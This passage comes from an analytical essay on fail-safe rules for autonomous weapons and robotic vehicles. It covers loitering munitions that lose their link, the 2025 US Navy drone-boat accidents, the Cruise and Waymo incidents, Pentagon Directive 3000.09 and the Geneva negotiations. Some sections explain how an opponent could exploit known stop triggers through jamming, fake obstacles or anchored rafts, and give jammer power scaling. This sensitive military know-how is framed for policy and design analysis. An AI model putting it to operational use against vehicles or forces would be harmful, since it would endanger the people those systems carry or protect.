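Designers can set different rules for different stages of the flight. A munition could continue if the operator had confirmed its target before the link failed, and stop if it was still searching. Suppose that 40 of the 60 munitions in the example had a confirmed target and only 2 percent of those would hit something wrong. Letting those 40 continue gives 28 hits and 0.8 unintended engagements. Stopping the 20 that were still searching gives up 14 hits, a third of the total, but prevents 2.2 unintended engagements, nearly three-quarters of the total.

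A confirmation should also expire. A 15-second confirmation covers the whole 12.5-second dive, but a munition that misses cannot climb and attack again a minute later on the same confirmation. A fixed gun position might justify a longer period than a car. Over a town, the designer could make the confirmation lapse as soon as the link fails, although the munition would need reliable position data to apply that rule.

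The software could also compare the current picture with the one the operator approved, and turn the munition away if they no longer match. If the comparison were too strict, the munition would turn away whenever dust or a shadow crossed the target. A looser comparison might fail to register the ambulance as a change. The munition also needs somewhere to go after turning away, and enough height and battery to get there.

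The US Army's Switchblade 400 appears to be heading towards this kind of design. Army Recognition's *AeroVironment Switchblade 400 drone joins US Army LASSO program* reports that onboard software helps to classify and track targets when communications are poor, while the operator still authorises the final attack and can wave it off. This works while some messages get through. If the link fails completely, the operator can't give a new authorisation or wave the munition off, so whether it can attack depends on whether an earlier approval remains valid.

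Such a rule would also prevent an enemy from saving a target that the operator had already confirmed by cutting the link during the dive. The enemy would have to cut it earlier, while the munition was farther away. The jammer in the example would need 16 times the power to do so at 2,000 metres instead of 500.

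## Robot boats and vehicles for which stopping was the hazard

Unlike a munition in flight, a boat or car can stop and wait as a fail-safe. But a stopped vehicle can be in someone's way, and people may have to come and move it. This caused trouble in 2025 for US Navy test boats off California and self-driving taxis in San Francisco.

### Three accidents off California

The U.S. Navy wants boats that travel in swarms without human command. This is more ambitious than Ukraine's attack boats, which are mostly remote-controlled and cost close to $250,000 each, Reuters reported in August 2025. The American boats can cost up to a few million dollars.

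In May 2025 the Navy was trying to launch and recover more than 30 drone boats from a combat ship when more than a dozen rejected their inputs and automatically idled as a fail-safe. This left them adrift among the other vessels in the exercise. Crews towed them to shore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. The account comes from The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), which the blog post *“Fake It till You Make It,” Huh?* (2025) quotes at length.

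Unlike a parked car, an idling boat moves. In a one-knot current it drifts 18.5 kilometres in ten hours.

The boats ran Lattice, autonomy software made by the American company Anduril. In a follow-up report, four sailors accused the company of misguiding the military and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was immediately corrected and vetted. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Both statements could be true, since the sailors were warning about future risk. Anduril responded to the reporting in a blog post, writing "We do fail … a lot", according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*.

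"Rejected" does not establish whether the fault was in the boats or in the commands they received. But the number of boats that idled points strongly to a shared cause. If each of 30 boats had an independent 5 percent chance of idling, a dozen or more would idle in about one of every 110 million exercises.

On 23 June, support vessels were towing several 16-foot boats called GARCs out of a harbour, with the GARCs' engines in neutral and their autonomy software off. An operator on the dock mistakenly sent one of them a message that disabled the lock on its autonomy mode. The software was set to keep the boat 80 metres from all other objects, and the boat sped away from its tug while still tied to it. It capsized the tug and threw the captain into the water, then turned back towards him, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain steered his vessel between them. The accident took three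 minutes, according to an extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026).

The 80-metre rule was a safeguard against collisions, but a boat on a short tow line cannot obey it. The tug's captain had no way to take control of the boat. In a statement quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the Navy blamed an "inadvertent command", but it did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it. L3Harris, which made the software, said the operator was not its employee. The operator's mistake explains how the accident started, but the design let one message from the dock remove the lock, and the test plan gave the nearest person no stop button. Engineers later added a physical button that blocks such commands, which is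 a good fix because it cannot be pressed by radio.

In July a drone boat stalled during another test. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea, had built the boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the moving boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave just before the collision. At 22 knots, the speed BlackSea quotes for its GARC, a boat covers 80 metres in about seven seconds.

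The cause of the stall is not public. An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both the June and July accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' systems and autonomy software from other companies. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, though the company defended the safety of its product.

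The July collision required two failures, one boat stalling and the other not avoiding it. A simple rule in the test plan that every nearby boat slows down when one stalls might have prevented the collision.

### The minimal risk condition

Makers of self-driving cars use the term minimal risk condition for the stable, stopped state a car should reach when it cannot or should not finish its trip. Some risk remains, because a car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind. Pulling over gets it out of traffic, but the car must first drive to the kerb despite whatever went wrong.

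On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car detected her and braked hard but still hit her, and she fell underneath it. The car then moved to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres). She spent almost a year in hospital.

Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, uses the case to show how badly such software handles unexpected events. Missy Cummings is an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, and the US Office of Naval Research paid for part of her work. She notes that the car had no sensors to detect a person underneath it. Its accelerometers registered a collision just after its camera detected the pedestrian, but the software did not use this to infer where the pedestrian was. The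 car also sped up even though its software had predicted the collision at least seven seconds ahead.

Clearing the lane is sensible after most minor collisions, but it was disastrous here because the software treated the lack of a detection as evidence that nobody was there. A car that has stopped should need stronger evidence to move off than it needed to stop. A safer rule would keep a car stationary after it hits a person until someone has looked underneath. This would prevent the car from dragging anyone, although it would sometimes block a street because it had mistaken a plastic bin for a person.

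Self-driving cars also brake for obstacles that do not exist. In half of the self-driving car crashes in California in 2023, another vehicle hit the car from behind, compared with about 30 percent of crashes involving human drivers. Cummings says false detections, perhaps caused by shadows or a low sun, may explain the difference, and that there is no known way to prevent them.

These percentages are shares of crashes rather than crash rates, so they do not show that self-driving cars are hit from behind more often than human drivers. If self-driving cars had 100 crashes over some distance and human drivers had 200, the self-driving cars would be hit from behind 50 times and the human drivers 60 times. The figures do suggest that needless stops account for a large share of the crashes self-driving cars still have. In a military convoy, where vehicles follow each other closely, one false detection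 could cause a pile-up.

### The night the taxis waited for help

On 20 December 2025 a power failure cut off as many as 130,000 customers in San Francisco and darkened traffic lights at major intersections. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

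The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote employee before it moves. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests, and the backlog delayed some answers. The power failure also knocked out mobile networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports, and this may have made matters worse.

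How long cars wait depends on how close together their requests arrive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one crossing in 20 prompts a request, which makes 350 requests, and that ten employees each take 30 seconds to answer one. Together they can answer 20 a minute. If the requests arrive evenly over five hours, just over one comes in each minute and hardly any car waits. If they all arrive at once, the last car waits 17 and a half minutes.

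Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some of the waiting robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars in the right order. This is difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car as independent. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) reports that at least one city official said the cars had impeded emergency vehicles.

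Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. By January 2026 it was updating the whole fleet to give the cars more context about regional power failures, according to Smart Cities Dive. *Waymo explains why its robotaxis got stuck during the SF blackout* quotes the company as saying that the cars would then cross dark signals "more decisively".

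With fewer checks, a car is more likely to go when it should have waited, though the extra context can partly offset this. A single dark signal is unusual and may mean that the camera has failed, but during a known power failure in the city, the software should treat a hundred of them as normal.

### Why simultaneous stops are worse

Towing has the same bottleneck as remote assistance. If three support boats each need 90 minutes to tow in one drifting boat and return, they can clear a single breakdown in 90 minutes. Thirteen breakdowns take five rounds, or seven and a half hours, and the last boat drifts for most of that time.

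A military fleet can also lose all its protection at once if its boats stop together. Suppose 30 boats escort a convoy. If one stops on every mission, the other 29 can close the gap. If all 30 stop on one mission in 30, the average number of stopped boats per mission is the same, but the convoy has no escort on that mission.

Using software from several companies makes it less likely that one flaw will stop the whole fleet. But it also adds connections between systems, and a breakdown in such connections reportedly contributed to the accidents in June and July. A simpler remedy is to limit simultaneous stops. If several boats stop within a minute, the others could slow down and spread out instead, as long as their own steering and sensors still work.

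### Continuing in a reduced mode

In a reduced mode, a vehicle with a fault keeps its essential functions and gives up the rest. This needs more healthy equipment than a stop does:

| Situation | Full stop | Reduced mode | What has to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat rejects a command | Engine idles and the boat drifts | Boat holds its position at low speed, with its lights on | Engine, steering and a true position |
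| Taxi meets a dark signal | Taxi waits for an employee's answer | Taxi crosses slowly, taking turns | Detection of other traffic |
| Car has hit something | Car stays where it is | Car pulls over | Reliable evidence that nobody is in front or underneath |
| Armed boat loses its link | Boat drifts with its weapon aboard | Boat locks its weapon and sails away | Navigation, and a weapon lock separate from it |

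A boat that carries a gun or missiles can stop attacking without stopping its engine, an option that a diving munition lacks (last row). This is harder for a boat packed with explosive, because the boat itself is the weapon, but it may still be able to disarm its warhead and turn away.

The choice between stopping and continuing in a reduced mode depends largely on how well the software can diagnose its own faults. Suppose that stopping leads to an accident in 2 percent of faults. A reduced mode leads to one in 0.5 percent of faults if the software has correctly identified what still works, and in 10 percent if it has not. Out of 1,000 faults, stopping causes 20 accidents, while the reduced mode causes about 10 if the software misdiagnoses 50 of them. At these invented rates, the reduced mode causes fewer accidents as long as the software misdiagnoses fewer than about 16 percent of faults.

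The Cruise car should not have moved, because it had not identified the most important fact about its situation. For the boats in May, continuing to act may have been the better choice. Their engines were evidently running, so a simple routine that held them in position might have spared the crews a night of towing. That routine would have to be separate from the software that had rejected the inputs, or the same fault could disable it.

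### What an opponent can do with a known trigger

On a test range, a vehicle stops only when something goes wrong, but in war an enemy that has learned what makes it stop can trigger this deliberately. If boats idle whenever they lose their link, an enemy can halt the whole group by jamming it, then shoot at the stationary boats or tow them away. A fake obstacle could also stop a vehicle that brakes for anything it cannot identify.

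An adversary can exploit even a rule against collisions. A boat that must stay 80 metres from every object cannot pass between two objects less than 160 metres apart. A few anchored rafts could close a channel to it, and small craft could herd it towards the shore.

Keeping the triggers secret helps only until the enemy has watched a few boats or captured one. Requiring two different kinds of sensor to agree before the vehicle stops is more reliable, as is varying the response so that the boats do not all halt together. Designers can also use a wide margin in a crowded harbour and a narrower one in combat, though someone has to select the right setting. All these measures make it more likely that a boat will keep going towards a real obstacle.

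### From the test range to Bandar Abbas

Cummings argues that weapons with AI need physical tests, because simulation alone may never reveal their hidden faults. According to her, developers of self-driving cars had anticipated only the rarer types of crash, which made up 17 percent of the total, and discovered the commoner ones on real roads. She also says that every self-driving car company relies heavily on remote operators, whereas weapons move too fast for people to oversee them in the same way. (Part of her case against generative AI in weapons rests on tests of GPT-4, a model from 2023, and is out of date. The crash data do not depend on it.)

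The Navy's accidents support her view of testing. A simulation would have revealed the conflict between the 80-metre rule and the tow line only if someone had thought to include a tow line. Defense Tech Signals' *The Arsenal Isn't Ready Yet* rightly argues that test failures are normal, and become a problem when a company is already advertising its product as ready for battle. The article is about Anduril, but a navy can also present a system as ready while it is still failing tests.

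Cummings also regrets that car companies do not share what they learn from accidents the way airlines did when they introduced more automation in the 1990s. Rival boat makers did agree to start sharing safety lessons after the June accident, according to Isegoria's extract. Manson writes that the programme's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed boat at that time.

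In July 2026, American forces used three of Saronic's Corsair boats to strike a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base. Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) reports that this was the first American use of sea drones in combat. One strike with three boats is weak evidence that a larger fleet will keep moving. The GARC, which operators can control as a swarm, had its first live firing the same month. In June, the GAO, Congress's audit office, had called on the Navy to improve how it develops autonomous systems (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says*).

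## What American policy and the Geneva talks require

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires limits of time and area but sets no failure rates. The directive exempts unarmed vehicles, so it probably did not apply to the Navy's test boats off California, which carried no live ammunition. It would apply to similar boats with missiles aboard. In September 2026, 128 countries meeting in Geneva agreed on a text less demanding than the directive. In November they gave themselves two years to write an instrument that may or may not be legally binding.

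### Stop or ask

The directive requires an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

Suppose a crew gives a loitering munition 60 minutes, and in the 58th it detects a target three minutes' flight away. The munition can break off the attack or request more time from the crew. If jamming has cut its link, it has to break off, just as SAC's bombers had to turn back if they received no order to continue. But if the link fails in the 20th minute, the directive does not require an autonomous munition to stop searching.

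A semi-autonomous weapon may not choose new targets, with or without a communications link. The 2023 directive has no separate clause on lost links. A munition designed to choose new targets after losing contact is an autonomous weapon, which normally needs extra approvals.

Ending an engagement does not by itself put a munition in a safe state. The directive lets designers choose that state and doesn't require a self-destruct mechanism. It also excludes unexploded ordnance, so it sets no standard for duds left on the ground.

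The directive requires a weapon to stay within its limits but does not restrict how wide they can be. A nine-hour search over 10,000 square kilometres could comply if the commander intended it and the attack was otherwise lawful.

Weapons that use AI also need "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", even when they are operating within their limits. The United States included a similar safeguard in its 2023 Political Declaration on the military use of AI, which is not legally binding.

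This is hard to achieve in a weapon like the Harpy because its crew may be unable to contact it. An independent monitor on board, like NASA's Safeguard, could detect that the munition was leaving its area, but not that it had misidentified a civilian transmitter as a military radar.

### Tests against an opponent who adapts

The directive also requires realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", so a low failure rate in tests without an adversary is not enough. Suppose a weapon makes 299 test flights without an unintended engagement, enough to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of such flights go wrong. If an opponent then finds a false signal that causes an unintended engagement half the time, and uses it on one flight in five, at least 10 percent of flights will go wrong. Testers would have missed this unless they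 had tried to deceive the weapon themselves.

After a software change, the Pentagon's director of operational testing can require further tests of each new or revised operating state, such as a new lost-link mode. A change in how the weapon moves from one state to another may require retesting the whole system. The Fire Scout illustrates the danger, because its return routine reportedly failed while switching between states.

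For weapons that need senior approval, tests must also show before fielding that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Scharre treats the time between the first error and its correction as part of a weapon's damage potential, and quick reprogramming would shorten that time, at least for weapons still on the ground. But a hurried update can give every weapon in the fleet the same new fault.

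### Who needs approval

Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before they enter service. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will stop or ask when it cannot stay within its limits. The directive's other duties apply more widely:

| Weapon | Design and testing rules | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that selects its own targets | Yes | Yes, unless waived |
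| Guided missile that attacks only what an operator selected | Yes | No |
| Supervised battery defending a crewed base or ship against a missile attack | Yes | No |
| Unguided shell or bomblet | No | No |
| Landmine or sea mine | No | No |
| Unarmed drone or boat | No | No |

The exemption for supervised defences is understandable, because incoming missiles leave little time and a person can intervene. But it probably covers the Patriot in its anti-missile role, and Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 while people were supervising them. The directive still requires such a battery to pass realistic tests, though the three officials don't have to examine it.

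Excluding mines leaves out the oldest autonomous weapons. The omission matters less for landmines than for sea mines, because landmines have their own treaty, which sets numerical limits on how often they may fail.

A modified weapon needs a new review if its software, mission, surroundings, targets or expected opposition differ substantially from those already approved. A munition approved for a desert might need another review before an army uses it over a city. People can disagree about whether a difference is substantial, especially when the change consists of many small software updates.

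For "urgent military need", the reviewing officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review. The waiver does not cover the design and testing rules, so the weapon must still stay within its limits. But senior officials use the review to verify this, and without it the organisation that wants the weapon has more say in judging whether the evidence is good enough. The directive does not define urgency or say when a waiver expires.

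### How much failure is acceptable?

The directive defines failure broadly enough to include jamming, spoofing and decoys as well as broken parts, so a manufacturer can't dismiss an unintended engagement as the enemy's fault. But it defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This explicitly does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging anything.

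The directive sensibly allows for the harm a needless stop can do, but it sets no maximum rate of unintended engagements. At a rate of 1 in 100, a batch of 1,000 munitions would cause ten unintended engagements on average. At 1 in 10,000, it would take ten such batches to cause one on average. The directive's wording is compatible with either rate.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons gives one under secretary the job of overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it doesn't state any thresholds or require their publication. Different weapons may well need different thresholds, since an error by an anti-missile gun at sea usually endangers fewer bystanders than an error over a town. Until the Pentagon publishes some, outsiders can tell that a weapon passed but not how demanding the test was.

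The directive also binds only the Department of Defense, which can rewrite it.

### From the December draft to the September report

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also includes the landmine limits. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a text. An expert group worked on autonomous weapons for three years under a Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch.

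The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, prohibits using a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. It also lists measures that states "should" take, including limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The prohibition gives these limits some legal weight, because a weapon that searches for an unlimited time over an unlimited area is unlikely to have effects that anyone can anticipate. But the draft does not set a maximum time or area.

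UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists further drafts from June, July and 3 September 2026 before the final report. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the 3 September session, records the chair explaining his latest changes. The group adopted the report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, officially still 4 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes the Dutch foreign minister's announcement that 128 countries had agreed.

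Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what the final version lost. Together with the chair's explanation, it gives this picture of what became of the December text:

| December 2025 draft | By the final report |
|---|---|
| Operate under a responsible chain of command, with regard for ethics | Reference to ethics cut |
| Limit target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Probably kept in substance |
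| Stop the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without a person | Apparently kept, with new wording |
| Ensure timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralization mechanism | No reported change |
| Keep the system within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects | No reported change |
| Take all the rules into account in design, development and use | References to design and development cut |
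| Do not make, stockpile or transfer systems that cannot comply with the laws of war | Apparently cut |

The evidence for the limits on time and area is indirect. The chair described one measure as essentially the language of the group's 2023 report, with clarifications to make it operational. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, that report called for states to limit target types and the duration and scope of operations, so he was probably referring to the measure that contains these limits. The limit on the number of engagements is less certain, because Digital Watch's summary does not mention it.

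Neither the chair's overview nor Human Rights Watch's list mentions the deactivation and perimeter clauses. The clauses probably survived, since Human Rights Watch would have had good reason to object if they had been removed. Their exact wording may still have changed. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

Removing "design and development" is the most damaging cut for fail-safe design, because a commander in the field can shorten a weapon's search but cannot fit a self-destruct charge or a second radio. A duty on users puts some indirect pressure on designers, since an army that needs a safeguard has to buy weapons that have one. But a manufacturer could still sell a munition without the safeguard and leave the buyer responsible for its use.

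The final text also leaves out earlier references to reliability and traceability. The reference to reliability was the natural place to add a maximum failure rate later, and the one to traceability might have supported a requirement to record a weapon's position and decisions. Investigators need those records when a munition explodes outside its area.

Human Rights Watch adds that the scope shrank from all international law to the laws of war. The change could matter to a country like Estonia that is not fighting. When a stray drone hits its power station, such a country would rely mainly on its rights as a sovereign state, which come from other parts of international law.

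### When a chosen target becomes an old target

The limits apply only to weapons that fit the text's description of an autonomous weapon. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said on the last day that he understood the test to be whether a system "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging targets without a person. The designer's purpose does not matter, so a manufacturer can't avoid the limits by describing an autonomous mode as secondary. The Harop, which has both a supervised and an autonomous mode, would presumably count even when its crew is supervising it.

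However, one sentence excludes weapons sent against a specific target or group of targets that people have chosen. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" does not. The American directive makes almost the same distinction, and its examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks.

Ireland objected earlier in the week that this exclusion ignored the passage of time. Its delegate argued, according to another United Nations transcript, that the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels. Brazil had proposed tying the exclusion to the moment and circumstances of the attack, and countries including Panama, Nigeria and New Zealand spoke in favour.

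The objection is sound. Suppose a crew selects a column of six tanks in open country and launches a munition that takes two hours to find them. At 30 kilometres an hour, the column could have moved 60 kilometres and stopped in a village, and a truck carrying refugees might have joined it. The crew did choose the column, but before these changes. A missile that arrives in one minute leaves the column time to move only 500 metres.

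Some exclusion is still reasonable, because without one the text could cover an ordinary homing missile fired at a ship that the crew firing it can see, and many governments would refuse to sign. An exclusion that lapsed after a set number of minutes would separate the two cases better than a phrase about groups, but the chair's explanation contains no such limit.

### What "and/or" permits

The December wording on deactivation lets states rely on a command from an operator, a built-in mechanism, or both, although the two protect against different problems.

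Suppose an army launches 100 munitions and jamming cuts the command link to 60. The self-destruct mechanism, where there is one, fails on 5 percent, and the two kinds of failure are independent. (The rates are invented.)

| What the munitions have | Number nobody can stop early | Number still dangerous after the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 60 | 60 |
| Mechanism only | 100 | 5 |
| Both | 60 | 3 |

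All three armies could claim to have met the clause. The army with only the command has no safeguard on the 60 munitions that most need one, although they will eventually run out of fuel. The army with only the mechanism leaves very few munitions dangerous after the deadline, but it cannot call off an attack when an ambulance appears. The army with both leaves slightly fewer dangerous and regains control over 40 munitions.

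The clause has another gap because "in a timely manner" applies to deactivation but not clearly to the mechanisms after the "and/or". A munition that relied on a 120-day battery like the one in a Gator mine could therefore satisfy the clause even if its mission lasted an hour. The clause also treats self-destruction and self-deactivation as equivalent, though only self-destruction gets rid of the explosive.

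Replacing "and/or" with "and" would close some of these gaps, but every autonomous weapon would then need a receiver, which an enemy might learn to use against it, as SAC feared with its missiles. A radio would add cost but little safety to a missile with as short a flight as Brimstone's. A better rule might require both safeguards only for weapons that search for longer than a set time, say five minutes. That rule would be harder to negotiate, since every government would compare the limit with the weapons it already owns.

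The perimeter clause is similarly weak. It sets no maximum size, so a perimeter around a whole country would satisfy it. It also does not require the weapon to stop if it can no longer determine its location. The American directive is clearly stronger on this point, because it requires a weapon that cannot keep to its area to stop or get further input from its operator.

A limit on the number of engagements can apply to each weapon or to the whole group. A single-use munition automatically meets a per-weapon limit, but 100 of them can still make 100 attacks. The draft refers to the "scale of the operation", which suggests a limit on the whole group. That would require the munitions to share a count or the commander to launch fewer of them.

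### Could anyone check?

The December draft, like the Hague Convention of 1907, creates no inspectors. Governments review the legality of their own weapons and investigate their own incidents. The draft encourages them to share their review practices, but sharing is voluntary and they may withhold security and commercial secrets.

Even with inspectors, only some of the measures would be easy to verify:

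| Measure | What an inspector could examine | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Number of engagements | Warheads on each weapon | How many weapons a commander will launch together |
| Duration | Fuel or battery capacity | Any shorter limit in the software |
| Perimeter | Whether the software accepts a boundary | The boundary on a real mission, and whether the position was true |
| Deactivation by command | A demonstration | Whether it works under jamming |
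| Self-destruction | The mechanism itself | How often it fails |
| Fixed mission parameters | The source code, if the owner provides it | Whether deployed weapons run the same code |

Physical limits are the easiest to check. If an inspector finds that a munition's battery lasts 20 minutes, no software update can extend that time, though a bigger battery could. A 20-minute software limit in an aircraft with fuel for nine hours offers little assurance, because the owner could change it the day after the inspection.

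Source code would help an inspector verify a lost-link rule, but Türkiye stated before the report's adoption that nothing in it should require countries to share source code or training data. Other governments have reason to agree, because an enemy could use the same code to learn how to trigger the rule.

Investigating an incident might be easier than inspecting a stockpile. If a munition explodes ten kilometres outside its perimeter, its flight record could show whether the crew entered the wrong boundary, the receiver accepted a false position, or the software failed to enforce the limit. But the record may not survive the explosion, and if it does, the owner has a motive to keep it secret. A neutral laboratory and a standard, protected recorder would make the evidence more credible, but the December draft includes neither.

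### Who wants a treaty?

Human Rights Watch counts 76 states in favour of negotiating legally binding rules. Seventy of them are parties to the Convention, about 55 percent of its 128 parties. That would be enough to win a majority vote, but decisions require consensus. Austria argued at the preparatory meeting in September that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would not resolve the outstanding issues, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

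Russia told the same meeting that existing law already applies fully to these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide what form it should take. Under that approach, a government could treat a crew's choices before launch as sufficient control for the next nine hours. Türkiye joined the consensus but insisted that the report created no new obligations and should not be a step towards a treaty.

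The United States also joined the consensus, after pressing for changes. Human Rights Watch names it with Russia among the states that weakened the text, but does not attribute each deletion to a particular country. Several of the deleted ideas appear in the Pentagon's directive, which requires AI in weapons to be traceable and reliable, and the technology to be explainable to relevant personnel. If Washington sought those deletions, it opposed an international commitment to standards it already applies to itself. A government can have reasons for this, such as keeping the freedom to change its own rules, but the burden of meeting the standards is not a very persuasive one.

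The Red Cross wants a binding treaty. In a paper for the final session, it asked states to keep every element of the draft, presumably including the limits of time and area, and to add two more (ICRC, 2026). One would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. The other would restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A bus full of soldiers would not qualify, because only its use makes it a military target. These additions would reduce the harm from a weapon that fails to stop, because its intended targets would rarely resemble civilians, though they would not guarantee that its sensor could tell the two apart.

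The Review Conference met from 16 to 20 November. Beforehand, Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The conference instead gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, A News reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one, and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

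The two years leave time to settle the meaning of "and/or", or to set a time limit in minutes on an operator's choice of target. Russia and the other sceptics will have to agree to any such change if the group keeps working by consensus. A binding protocol would apply only to the countries that joined it.
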